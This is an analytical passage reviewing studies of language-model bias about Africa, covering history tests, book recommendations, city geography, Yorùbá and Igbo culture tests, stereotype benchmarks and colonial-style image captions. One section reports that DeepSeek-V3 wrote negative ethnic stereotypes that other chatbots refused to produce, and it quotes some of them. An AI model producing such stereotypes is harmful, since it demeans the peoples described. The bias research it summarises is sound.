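Here r₁ is the share of the "present" questions that the model got right, and the other three terms are the corresponding shares for the other three answers. Always answering "present" now scores 25%, the same as guessing. The seven models scored between 33.6% (Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B) and 46% (OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo).

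| Model | Sub-Saharan Africa | Europe | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42.6% | 44.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 43.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.9% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3% | 33.9% | 37.8% |
| Average of all seven models | 36.5% | 38.9% | 42.1% |

Every model except GPT-3.5 did worst on sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. GPT-3.5 did better on sub-Saharan Africa than on Europe. The average gap between Africa and Europe was only 2.4 points, and for GPT-4 Turbo it was within the margin of error. Europe came sixth out of eight regions. One would expect it to rank higher if the models' knowledge of the past came mainly from European libraries, although the questions about Europe may be harder. Models did best on the earliest periods, probably because so many features were plainly absent then. A region's score therefore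 depends partly on which centuries its questions cover.

"Sub-Saharan Africa" here means two places, the inland Niger delta in Mali (1,304 data points) and the coast of Ghana (243), which together make up 4% of the total. None of the database's study areas is in the Ethiopian highlands, the Congo basin, Great Zimbabwe or the Swahili coast, and Egypt is grouped with western Asia.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 25.2% on questions about the Ghanaian coast, no better than guessing. The seven models averaged 33.1% there and a similar 34.6% on Iceland, even though Iceland has a rich written record and the Harvard catalogue lists many old books in Icelandic. Most areas with fewer than 300 data points scored low, so missing text is not the only possible reason for the Ghanaian result.

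The answer key is another possible reason. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that Seshat draws mostly on English-language sources and that its choice of features may reflect the backgrounds of the people who run it. Important work on the Niger delta is in French, and some of the evidence is in Arabic manuscripts and oral tradition. A model that followed these French, Arabic or oral sources could lose points for a defensible answer.

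Most of this test's answers come from academic publications, but old books would not have helped much. Archaeologists began excavating Jenné-jeno, an ancient town in the Inland Niger Delta, in the 1970s. Their findings overturned the older view that trade with the Arab world had brought towns to the region. A model that relied on colonial-era books would tend to err toward the older view on such questions. Hauser and colleagues did not look for this pattern, but they published their data, so someone could check how many of the errors match outdated scholarship. They ran the test in August 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models.

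### Which authors models recommend

A test of which books models recommend shows a much clearer Western skew. Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Llama models to name or recommend between 5 and 100 books. The requests were for books in general, fiction, classics, the literary canon, the Western literary canon or the global literary canon. They set the models to give their most probable answer and collected 30,302 author-title pairs, then looked up each author's nationality, gender and race by hand.

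Of 1,298 authors, 52% were American and 20% British. About three-quarters were white. *Pride and Prejudice* was the most frequent title in all four models.

Few African authors appeared. The researchers' count by nationality includes 13 Nigerians, 5 South Africans, 2 Ghanaians and 2 Zimbabweans, plus one author each from Congo, Egypt, Cameroon, Sudan, Senegal and Morocco. That makes at most 28, or about 2%, excluding one or two ancient North Africans. Asking for the global canon rather than the plain "literary canon" raised the share of authors with a nationality from outside the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia only from 14% to 20%. Nigeria was the only African country to pass 1%.

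The list has no Kenyans. Unless the researchers recorded him under another nationality, the models never named Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, perhaps the best-known East African novelist. A shortage of text about him can't be the reason. Harris cites a survey of 105 teachers of African literature, mostly at American and European universities, in which Ngũgĩ was the writer taught most. Harris also found about 2,800 academic works on him in a large literary bibliography. The same bibliography has 128 on Shaaban bin Robert, who wrote in Swahili, and 92 on Mazisi Kunene, who wrote in Zulu. A shortage of text is a more plausible explanation for those two.

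Toro Isaza and Kopp also asked the models directly about each author on their list. The three larger models gave the right nationality at least 95% of the time. The models may therefore have information about many more African writers than they name when asked for the best books. Such a request tests which names come first, which strongly favors those repeated on millions of web pages.

It is hard to tell whether this skew comes from books, because a model can learn to recommend a novel from reviews, reading lists and Wikipedia without being trained on the novel itself. Six of the ten most frequent titles are old enough to be in the public domain in the United States, but the other four, including *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, are not, so copyright alone does not explain why *Things Fall Apart* is missing from the top ten.

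The researchers suspect the cause is English training text that repeatedly discusses a small range of authors. They compare their figures with the publishing industry, using ISBN registrations as a rough guide. The American share of authors matches the American share of registrations (both 52%), while Britain has 20% of the authors and only 3% of the registrations. The British excess fits a canon formed in the nineteenth century, whether the models learned it from old books or from modern lists of classics. The English-language prompts presumably also favoured writers in English, but that hardly explains the absence of Ngũgĩ, whose early novels are in English.

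In an earlier study summarised by Toro Isaza and Kopp, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested familiarity with the text of books rather than their titles. GPT-4 was more familiar with public-domain works, science fiction and fantasy, and least familiar with works by Black authors and with English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Of the two studies' results, this one is more closely tied to books, but public-domain novels are also widely available on the web, so it doesn't point to library scans in particular.

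### Locating African cities

Basic geography produces a smaller gap, and in some models no gap. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, gave models the name of a city with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked for its country. They used 4,913 cities, 582 of them in Africa. The ten models in the study range from BERT, from 2018, to Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of them:

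| Model | Africa | Europe | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19.2% | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| Llama 2 | 68.6% | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 66.2% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 | 70.6% | 70.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 70.9% | 79.8% |

The researchers conclude that Africa remains the continent that language models know least well. This holds for BERT, but GPT-3.5 did better on African cities than on European or North American ones. On capitals alone, it got 91% right in Africa and 82% in Europe. Shared names explain part of this, since some European and North American cities have the same name, and a model given "Athens" or "Rome" may choose the wrong continent. Even so, GPT-3.5's training data evidently included text linking African cities to their countries.

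Decoupes and colleagues suggest that BERT's geographical knowledge came from Wikipedia and Google Books, but the books in its training data were self-published ones from BookCorpus, not library scans.

Their other main finding is that African cities are unusually isolated inside the models. They measured this with an index that compares the distance between two cities' vectors with the distance on the map:

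GDI = (1 + D_sem) / (1 + D_geo)

D_sem is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and D_geo is the map distance on a scale from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means the model places the cities too far apart. In BERT, African countries average 1.09 and countries in Oceania average 0.88.

The index probably reflects where cities are located more than what the models have learned. Europe scores 1.11, even higher than Africa. The researchers attribute this to Eastern Europe, but European cities are also relatively near most of the world's large cities, which makes the index's denominator small, while cities in Oceania are far from nearly all of them. In all eight models for which the researchers give averages, Europe's figure is between 1.23 and 1.28 times Oceania's. Models trained so differently would be unlikely to agree this closely if the index reflected what they had learned.

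A simpler and more informative measure is how well map distance predicts the distance between cities' vectors. In BERT, map distance accounts for 25% of the variation in vector distance between European cities but only 7% between African ones. In the models' vectors, African cities are often closer to Western cities than to their neighbours. Decoupes and colleagues suspect this is because texts tend to mention African cities together with foreign ones. Colonial books would pair Dakar with Paris, but modern reports about aid, flights or football would also make such pairings. The figure for South American cities is also 7%, so the pattern is not unique to Africa.

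### Describing and recommending cities

Qadri and colleagues, who ran the travel test described earlier, also had Google's PaLM model describe 50 cities. For each city, they used five prompts and collected ten answers to each, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. In December 2022, three raters marked the themes in each description, such as culture, history, economy and social issues.

Raters found culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities, significantly less than for Europe, North America and Latin America. They found the economy in 20.0%, more than for any other continent. Nine of the ten cities with the least culture in their descriptions were in Africa or Asia. Qadri and colleagues connect this with the "single story" that the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie has criticised, in which the West treats Africa as a place of lack. However, culture was still slightly more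 common than the economy in the African descriptions.

The few published examples contain errors that seem to come from recent sources rather than Victorian ones. One answer describes what must be Lagos as the capital of Nigeria, which it ceased to be in 1991. Another describes a civil war in Mogadishu between al-Shabaab and a transitional government whose mandate ended in 2012. Both statements were once true but are out of date by a decade or more, so they probably came from the web or modern reference works. A third answer gets colonial history wrong, dating the Portuguese founding of Luanda to the early sixteenth century instead of the 1570s.

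The travel recommendations are weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they seem. The model, PaLM 2, recommended southern Africa in 4% of its answers, always Cape Town, and northern Africa in 3%, mostly Marrakech. Australia and New Zealand also appeared in only 3%, which is unlikely to reflect a lack of text about Sydney. Like the lists of great books, the answers reflect what the model ranks first. The consequences for Africa may be just as bad, because a user who asks for one city to visit will not see the model's lower-ranked choices.

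### Yorùbá etiquette and Igbo proverbs

African researchers have begun to write their own tests, and some of the scores are surprisingly high. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) includes 65 questions on the norms and taboos of the Yorùbá, a people mainly of south-western Nigeria. In one, a young man is sitting in a room when an elder comes in, and the model must decide who greets first. The correct answer is the younger person, though the usual rule elsewhere might be that whoever enters greets first. The options for each question include the correct answer, an invented custom, and a culturally neutral answer that the team got by asking a chatbot about the same situation without the cultural details.

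| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 52.3% |

The questions are the same in both languages, so the drop must come from language rather than from missing information about Yorùbá custom. The models' wrong answers in Yorùbá were mostly the invented custom. GPT-5 chose it six times and the neutral answer once, so it was not defaulting to Western manners.

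GPT-5's drop on the 65 questions amounts to six answers. The design may also be flawed, because the team wrote the correct answer as the first option, and it is still first in the example they print. If it stayed first throughout the test, a model that tends to choose the first option would have scored too high.

A larger test of Igbo culture suggests that multiple-choice questions make models look more knowledgeable than they are. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions from community sources and had native speakers check them. The questions cover proverbs, food, kinship, festivals, funerals and manners. One question is what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts. The wrong answers include Western customs, customs of other ethnic groups and generalisations about Africa as a whole. The team asked every question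 both with four options and without any.

When given answer options, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% in English and 46.1% in Igbo. AfriqueQwen, a model trained specifically on African languages, fell from 99.5% to 74.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only about one percentage point.

Without answer options to choose from, most models did poorly even in English. A native speaker scored 1,415 short answers to 59 of the questions for accuracy, depth, language and social appropriateness. For most models, switching to Igbo lowered the scores for language and appropriateness but did not significantly lower those for accuracy or depth, which were already low. Uzor and colleagues conclude that models had been recognising the right option without being able to explain the custom. Using another model as the judge did not work because it agreed with people about the quality of the language but not about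 whether the content was right.

The weak English answers are the better evidence that training text on Igbo life is scarce or shallow. It is not clear that old books are the cause, and they might even help. The missionary George Basden's *Among the Ibos of Nigeria*, published in 1921, is in the public domain in the United States. A model could have learned about a funeral custom from Basden, a Nigerian website or Achebe's novels, and researchers cannot tell which from the test.

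Uzor and colleagues also give an example of the problems that arise when outsiders write the questions. BLEnD, a widely used test of everyday knowledge across cultures, includes questions about what people in northern Nigeria eat at Thanksgiving and how they celebrate Halloween. According to Uzor and colleagues, people there celebrate neither, so a wrong answer to these questions points to a flaw in the test rather than the model.

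### Questions in African languages

Models also do worse in African languages than in English on tasks that don't test cultural knowledge. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares nine models on seven tasks, including mathematics and reading comprehension, in 14 African languages, and finds that all nine do better in English on average. The gap varies a good deal by language. For example, Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English.

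*Afri-MCQA* (2026) comes closest to separating language skill from cultural knowledge. Native speakers wrote its 7,500 question-and-answer pairs, which cover 15 languages and 12 countries in both text and speech. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, scored close to zero on open-ended picture questions in African languages. Control questions that test only language skill also showed large gaps, so some of the near-zero scores must come from failing to understand the question.

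Scanned Western libraries hold so few books in African languages that they can have done little to cause or relieve this problem. Their influence is more likely to show up in English answers to open-ended questions about the precolonial and colonial past. None of these tests includes such questions. HiST-LLM covers the period but offers four fixed options, and the Yorùbá and Igbo tests cover customs. A test of African history modelled on the Igbo one would need historians from the region to write the questions and judge the answers by hand.

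## Tests of how deployed models describe African people

A model can answer questions about Yorùbá etiquette correctly and still describe Yorùbá people in a narrow or demeaning way. Researchers have tested for this by comparing the probabilities models give to stereotyped sentences, having a model rank countries, and reading the stories, answers and captions that models write. Openly colonial vocabulary appeared mainly in the captions, which came from an image system rather than a chatbot.

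### Stereotypes collected in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria

For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) asked 107 volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria which stereotypes they knew about gender, age, profession, ethnic group and religion. They collected 1,163 statements from the answers. About two-thirds of the volunteers were from Nigeria. The team recruited through social media and personal contacts, so it heard little from rural people without internet access.

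The team paired each stereotype with its opposite. "Old people are intelligent" went with "Old people are unintelligent". Where an attribute had no natural opposite, they added "not", as in "Maasai are warriors" and "Maasai are not warriors". From the probabilities that a model gave the two sentences, the researchers calculated

bias score = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite).

A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the other sentence in the pair. The bias preference ratio is the share of pairs with a positive score, so 0.5 means no overall preference and 1 means the stereotype is more probable in every pair.

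| Model | Preference ratio | Categories with the strongest preference |
|---|---|---|
| *2019–2022* | | |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.69 | Age, profession |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.69 | Age, profession, gender |
| GPT-Neo | 0.71 | Age, profession, gender |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.63 | Age, profession, gender |
| BioGPT Large | 0.55 (not significant) | Religion, marginally |
| FinBERT | 0.50 (not significant) | None |
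| *2023–2024* | | |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | Age, profession, religion |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.70 | Age, profession |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | Age, profession, gender |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | Age, profession, gender |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | Age, profession, gender |

Nine of the eleven models showed a statistically significant preference for stereotypes. The four older general-purpose models averaged 0.68 and the five newer ones 0.73, so there is no sign of improvement. Qwen 2.5 scored 0.91 on age and 1.00 on profession, and Gemma 2 scored 0.86 and 0.87. Preferences about ethnic groups and regions were less consistent.

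Only 184 of the 1,163 statements, or 16%, concern ethnic groups, and the results were weakest for these. Some of the other statements, such as that the old are wise or that lawyers lie, are also common far outside Africa. The overall scores therefore reflect how models treat age, jobs and gender more than how they describe African peoples.

The way the team built the opposites probably also raised the scores. Suppose a model gives the word "not" a 5% chance after "Igbo people are". For the sentences with and without "not" to be equally likely, "business-oriented" would have to be 20 times as likely after "are not" as after "are". "Unintelligent" is also a much rarer word than "intelligent". Qwen's perfect score on profession suggests something like this is happening, because it means the model preferred every stereotype about every job, flattering or hostile. A control sentence about another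 group would help. If a model prefers "Belgians are business-oriented" to its negation just as strongly, its preference in the Igbo pair does not reflect a stereotype about Igbo people.

Le Beux and colleagues suggest that specialised training may explain the low scores of BioGPT, which learned from biomedical papers, and FinBERT, which learned from financial text. But random guessing would also produce a ratio of 0.50. FinBERT is designed to classify the sentiment of financial text, so it may simply be bad at judging ordinary sentences.

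Even a cleaner version of this test would not isolate a Western view of Africa, because the volunteers reported what people in their own countries say. Their examples include Yoruba people being loud, Luo people proud and Kikuyu people money-driven. European travel writers also favoured a few of the stereotypes, such as the Maasai as warriors, but the scores don't separate those from the rest. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, which includes Project Gutenberg books, and scored almost the same as GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. This is only a hint that a small amount of old text makes little difference here, because the models also differ in size and in much else.

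To enlarge the dataset, the team wanted a model to write more stereotypes in the style of the collected ones. Safeguards prevented GPT-5, Claude and Gemini from writing negative stereotypes, so the team used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Reviewers judged about 95% of its first 500 pairs appropriate for the dataset. The enlarged set includes claims that Fulani herders are always armed and looking for a fight, and that Kikuyu businessmen betray their partners.

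At least one widely used chatbot has thus learned detailed ethnic stereotypes and will write them on request. The other three may have learned them too, despite their safeguards. Much of the added material, such as references to Lagos socialites who live off fraud, is too recent to have come from a colonial-era book.

### Results for models from late 2025

*SAFARI*, a similar dataset that Google Research built with two African partner organisations, includes results for newer commercial models. Interviewers telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and collected 3,534 stereotypes, more than half of them about ethnic groups. People in Ghana and Kenya supplied most of the 128 stereotypes that mention witchcraft, black magic or rituals.

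The test checks whether a model draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. In an invented example based on a dataset entry about the Mijikenda, who live on the Kenyan coast, the first sentence is "A lazy person bought a coat" and the second is "A Mijikenda person bought a coat". Neither implies the other, so a model that infers one from the other may be relying on the stereotype that Mijikenda people are lazy. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models made such an inference in English, with the figure for the local language in brackets.

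| Country (local language) | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (Swahili) | 23.6 (19.8) | 36.2 (38.8) | 19.1 (16.8) | 22.0 (17.0) | 21.8 (20.6) | 28.5 (26.9) |
| Ghana (Akan) | 9.2 (9.6) | 21.4 (34.4) | 4.5 (7.8) | 9.3 (19.5) | 12.9 (27.2) | 14.1 (29.5) |
| Nigeria (Hausa) | 8.8 (17.0) | 18.7 (30.7) | 8.1 (9.3) | 7.8 (16.8) | 11.0 (16.0) | 15.8 (30.2) |
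| South Africa (Zulu) | 5.7 (5.2) | 16.0 (18.6) | 2.5 (3.2) | 4.5 (4.2) | 7.2 (8.3) | 12.1 (17.8) |

For Google and OpenAI, the newer model did worse than the older one in 15 of 16 comparisons. (The two Claude models belong to the same generation but differ in size.) Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate in every country and language. These results suggest that the problem may not fade as models improve.

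*SAFARI* offers no explanation for the increase. Newer models may have learned more stereotypes, since a model can't apply a stereotype about the Kisii of Kenya that it hasn't learned. The published results also lack a control showing how often each model makes the same mistake with an attribute that nobody associates with the group, so some of the wrong inferences could be errors of logic, though newer models should make fewer of those.

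In *SAFARI*'s table, models stereotyped more in English than in the local language in only 7 of 24 comparisons, five of them for Kenya. *SAFARI* describes the English rate as higher in many cases, and suggests this may be because models often fail to produce meaningful text in the local language. That is unlikely to explain the Kenyan result, since Swahili is probably the best supported of the four languages. In Akan and Hausa, every model stereotyped more than it did in English. Safety training mostly in English could explain this, but nobody has tested that explanation.

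### Twenty million forced choices

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rank countries. Between March and May 2025 they sent it 20.3 million questions covering 311 comparisons, such as which of two places is safer, has smarter people or has better bread. Some questions instead compared American, British or Brazilian states, cities or neighbourhoods, so African places appear only in the comparisons of countries.

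The researchers paired each of 197 countries and territories with every other one in both orders, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. In each pair, a country gained a point if the model chose it in both orders, lost a point if the model chose the other in both, and otherwise scored zero. Total scores could therefore run from −196 to +196. The researchers instructed the model to reply with only a name and added, "You have to pick one."

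Most African countries ranked in the lowest group for "smarter", and Chad ranked last. Only Tunisia and South Africa ranked above the middle. Much of Africa also ranked low for "more artsy", except Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia, and sub-Saharan Africa ranked low for bread. Small countries outside Africa, such as Brunei and the Marshall Islands, held the lowest places for both "more artsy" and bread. Nigeria ranked high for music and musicians, while Western Sahara ranked last for musicians.

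A forced choice exaggerates whatever preference a model has. Part of the reason is a setting called temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If a model leans towards one of two answers with probability p, then at temperature T it gives that answer with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

The researchers set T to 0.1 to keep the answers stable. At that setting, a 60% lean towards one country becomes a 98% chance of naming it, and the country earns the same point as it would for a 99% lean. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers one country over another, and Chad could come last because of many slight preferences for other countries.

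Real users also get a different kind of answer from the ones given in a forced-choice test. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in its normal interface for the best country in the world, it gave a long reply with several criteria and several countries. All of the countries were rich and most were Western, so the reply still leaned in a similar direction to the forced-choice answers.

About 16% of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for questions about stupidity, ugliness, laziness and other insults, and least common for questions about safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that post-training is responsible. If so, it did not stop the model from ranking countries by how smart their people are, even though a low ranking implies much the same thing as calling them stupid.

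They attribute the ranking on "smarter" mainly to words that often occur together online, as in "smart Finns", and not to educational statistics, but they did not compare the ranking with any statistics. Chad has one of the world's lowest literacy rates, so the model may be treating schooling as intelligence. That would still be unfair to people in Chad, but it would be a different error from repeating a Victorian hierarchy of races.

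The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) presents the result as a finding about ChatGPT, but the test was narrower. The researchers used a cheap model through the developer interface. They compared it with the larger GPT-4o on only one question, which asked which countries are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people, and the two models' choices differed by 3%.

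### Stories about Nompilo and Schalk

Open-ended prompts are closer to ordinary use, though their results are harder to count. For *Insidious by Design*, two academics at South African universities gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, nearly always in the free versions. Of these, 96 asked for stories, with each model continuing two openings for each of 12 names. In one opening the character gets out of bed, and in the other they collect a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification.

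The researchers also found that characters with Black African names tended to face money troubles and draw strength from a family's sacrifices. Fathers of the Black male characters were often dead or missing before the story began. In a ChatGPT story, Mthokozisi Sithole makes his bed as his grandmother taught him and whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu. Characters with Afrikaans names had plans, as in one of Grok's stories, where Schalk has a full bursary to study mechanical engineering at Stellenbosch.

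The researchers' printed examples don't make a fair comparison, however. Schalk's timetable of celebrations, university registration and the engineering society seems to come from the certificate opening, where a school-leaver would naturally think about university. Mthokozisi's morning seems to come from the opening about getting out of bed. He also has a notebook with a business idea and a list of goals, which another reader might count as plans. Comparing stories from the same opening would be a better test, and the researchers have those stories because every model received both openings for every name.

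The researchers interpreted the stories themselves and published no counts, and each model wrote only one story per name and opening. They call the study exploratory and the findings suggestive. The three clearly Afrikaans names all belong to men, so differences between their stories and Nompilo's could reflect gender as well as race. The pattern of absent fathers is more convincing because the researchers report it specifically for Black men.

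One accidental result supports the idea of a Western default. Sioux McKenna, one of the two researchers, used her own name for a character, and ChatGPT put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna repeated the prompt while logged in to her account, the character became a South African academic drinking rooibos tea, evidently because the model had information about her from the account. Tests that use a fresh account may therefore overstate the bias that regular users see, or at least miss how much it varies between them.

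### African development without African thinkers

*Insidious by Design* used its other 16 prompts to put four questions about development to each model, such as how African countries can achieve it and how aid organisations should work there. The answers listed familiar aims like good governance, infrastructure, education and a more varied economy. They usually described words like "underdeveloped" as contested but still used them.

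None of the answers mentioned the Egyptian economist Samir Amin, the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe or the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon. The answers briefly acknowledged colonialism, but none presented the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction caused African underdevelopment. One answer from Claude cited the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, whose book *Dead Aid* argues that aid keeps African countries dependent, but only as an example of disagreement about aid.

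The omission matters because a student who asks such a question gets a competent answer and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. It is less clear that the models favour Western thinkers, because the researchers don't report how often the answers named Western economists. If the answers named hardly anyone, the absence of Amin and Mbembe reflects a general lack of attribution. The researchers' stronger point is that the answers left out the ideas themselves as well as the names.

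They suspect that African scholarship is too rare in the training data to appear in the models' answers, but acknowledge that models can write about African thinkers when asked. As with the lists of great books, the problem may be what a model mentions first rather than what it has learned. Old books would not have helped in either case, because most of these thinkers published after 1950.

### "Is Africa a slum?"

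Direct questions about the continent produce milder language. Makura's team at Africa No Filter asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot whether Africa is a slum, whether it is civilised and which news about it they "remember" most. The chatbots rejected the most extreme stereotypes but still focused on poverty, instability and disease. They repeatedly called Africa "resilient", "diverse" and "vibrant". The news they mentioned was overwhelmingly about war, coups and famine, with little about innovation.

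Calling people "resilient" praises them for enduring hardship and so assumes the hardship. The word is also common in the language of charities and development agencies today, whereas a Victorian writer would have been more likely to answer the question about civilisation with "no".

Makura's exercise is weak evidence of how often chatbots talk this way. Makura, an advocate, reported it in an opinion column for the news site Semafor and did not give the number of prompts, the full answers or the method of judging them. The questions also influence the answers, because a chatbot that has just denied that Africa is a slum will probably go on to discuss poverty. News about any large region is mostly bad, so asking the same questions about Asia or Latin America would show how much of the pattern is specific to Africa.

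The rejection of extreme stereotypes fits Le Beux and colleagues' finding that GPT-5, Claude and Gemini would not produce hostile material. Post-training seems to stop chatbots from insulting Africans in reply to a direct question, but it does much less to change which subjects come up.

### Captions for photographs of human zoos

The closest match to the wording of colonial texts comes from Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures in words. In July 2024, for *‘We can see a savage’* (2025), Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues gave it 100 photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions in which Europeans and Americans put colonised people on display in zoos, parks and world fairs. Such exhibitions were most common from the 1870s to the 1930s. Sixty of the photographs showed people from Africa.

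Midjourney generated 3,839 captions. The researchers calculated their percentages from a subset of 2,000, with 20 captions for each photograph. They looked for five kinds of harm, and a caption could contain more than one.

| Harm | Typical content | Captions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | The wrong people or customs, clothing described as rags | 1,090 | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | People reduced to a type, such as "tribal" or "traditional" | 832 | 41.6% |
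| Othering | People as exotic, violent or primitive | 568 | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Adults as children, captives as happy and playing | 535 | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | People as animals, objects or monsters | 221 | 11.1% |

The table combines African and other subjects, and its categories are broad. Essentialism covers "African savages" but also words like "traditional", "native" and "jungle", which often appear in modern travel writing. The 41.6% is therefore not the share of captions with openly colonial language, which has no separate figure. The whole team discussed the categories, but one researcher did the coding, and the paper gives no measure of how far a second coder would have agreed.

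Some of the captions, which mention "savages", "barbarians" and "the Dark Continent", are much closer to period writing than anything in the chatbot studies. The researchers could compare the captions with surviving posters, guidebooks and newspaper reports about the exhibitions. A 1930 circus poster and a Midjourney caption for people exhibited by the same circus both compare the people's lips to those of crocodiles or alligators. The word "savage" could have come from almost any source, but such an odd comparison is hard to attribute to chance.

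Another of the researchers' examples is weaker than it looks, because Midjourney may have copied its wording from text printed on the photograph. The photograph shows people from Cape Lopez, in what is now Gabon, and both the original caption and Midjourney's refer to savages and a butchery ritual. Seventeen of the photographs had legible captions printed on them, and the researchers say the system seems to have responded to the printed text in this case.

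The photographs were also likely to bring out old language, since an old photograph of a staged "native village" may have the same effect as a prompt written in Victorian prose. The researchers chose pictures that are common online because Midjourney had probably trained on them, perhaps together with their original descriptions. They did not test modern photographs of Africans or old photographs of Europeans, either of which would have shown how much the language depended on the subject and how much on the period.

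Many captions were wrong, and some mixed old and new ideas. One misidentified a German zoo director as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. In a photograph from the 1958 Brussels world fair, white visitors feed a Congolese girl across a fence. The caption described this as a scene of inclusion, a modern idea that no colonial writer would have applied to it.

Alenichev and colleagues say the system carries a colonial way of seeing, but that they "can only speculate" about how it acquired it. They imagine it passing through diaries, newspapers, scientific articles, museum labels, jokes and present-day racism. Scanned library books would be at most one part of that path.

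The study is good evidence that a commercial system can produce colonial vocabulary without being asked, but it does not show that chatbots would do the same. Midjourney's filters rejected 34 of the 134 photographs the researchers tried, but the captions for the rest show that Midjourney did far less to control its system's wording than chatbot developers do. The version in the study, Midjourney 6, is also more than two years old.

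### Who should judge the answers

Judging stories and captions is slow and requires people who know the communities described. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five communities to assess 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. The communities were the Hausa of Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the Xhosa of South Africa and speakers of Xichangana in Mozambique. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, wrote the stories from detailed profiles of the characters. Each participant practised on 20 stories before judging 40 and joining group discussions, which totalled about 30 hours.

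Stereotyping was only one of eight faults they identified, so tests that look only for stereotypes will miss most of them. Others included leaving out something important, breaking a social norm and forcing in a cultural detail where it didn't belong. A familiar name, food or greeting made a story convincing only if it suited the situation. By that standard, Mthokozisi's whispered isiZulu might count for or against ChatGPT's story, and a Zulu reader would be the right person to decide.

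The researchers also asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, to score the same stories from 0 to 100. This is the nearest thing to a result for models from 2026, although they judged stories rather than wrote them. Their scores correlated closely with those of the Luo participants (0.82 to 0.89) and fairly well with those of the Hausa participants (0.67 to 0.80). For the Xhosa stories, no model's scores correlated with people's to a statistically significant degree. For the Xichangana stories, the models gave scores 35 to 45 points higher than people from the community did.

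The Xichangana stories were the only ones in Portuguese, which may have contributed to the gap. The figures for each community are also rough, because each had only about four participants and 40 stories. But a 35-point gap on a 100-point scale is too large to ignore. A developer who relied on these models to check stories for Mozambique would have passed many that local readers found wrong.

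## Whether old books or other causes explain the failures

Testing a chatbot can show that it never recommends Nairobi or that it often leaves the father out of a Black South African boy's story, but not what caused these failures. Old books are one possible cause. Others are the scarcity of African text on the web, the filters that developers run over that text, post-training, and ambiguities in the languages themselves. Several of these causes probably act at once, but each should leave somewhat different traces.

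### What old print would leave behind

A model that learned about Africa from books published before 1930 should repeat the mistakes in those books. It might call Ethiopia "Abyssinia" in an answer about the present, or refer to people as "natives". It might also repeat racial science, such as the "Hamitic" theory that a supposedly Caucasian people had brought civilisation to Africa. A model that learned from modern news would focus on war, famine and aid instead. Outdated names can help date the source. "Zaire" was the Congo's official name from 1971 to 1997, so it points to late twentieth-century text, while "Swaziland", renamed Eswatini in 2018, could come from almost any older web page.

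Vocabulary is weaker evidence than it looks, because modern writers use many of the same words. "Tribe" is still common in journalism and tourism, and many Africans use it themselves. Suppose old books make up a share s of the training text, and a phrase is r times as frequent in them as in everything else. The share of the phrase's occurrences that come from old books is then

sr / (sr + 1 − s).

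If s, the share of training text that comes from old books, is 2%, and a phrase is ten times as frequent in old books as in the rest of the text, only 17% of its occurrences come from old books. The phrase would have to be 49 times as frequent for half of its occurrences to come from them. "Tribe" is almost certainly below that threshold, though some colonial place names and spellings might reach it. Modern historians discuss the Hamitic theory in order to reject it, so a model that asserts the theory is better evidence of old books' influence than one that only mentions it.

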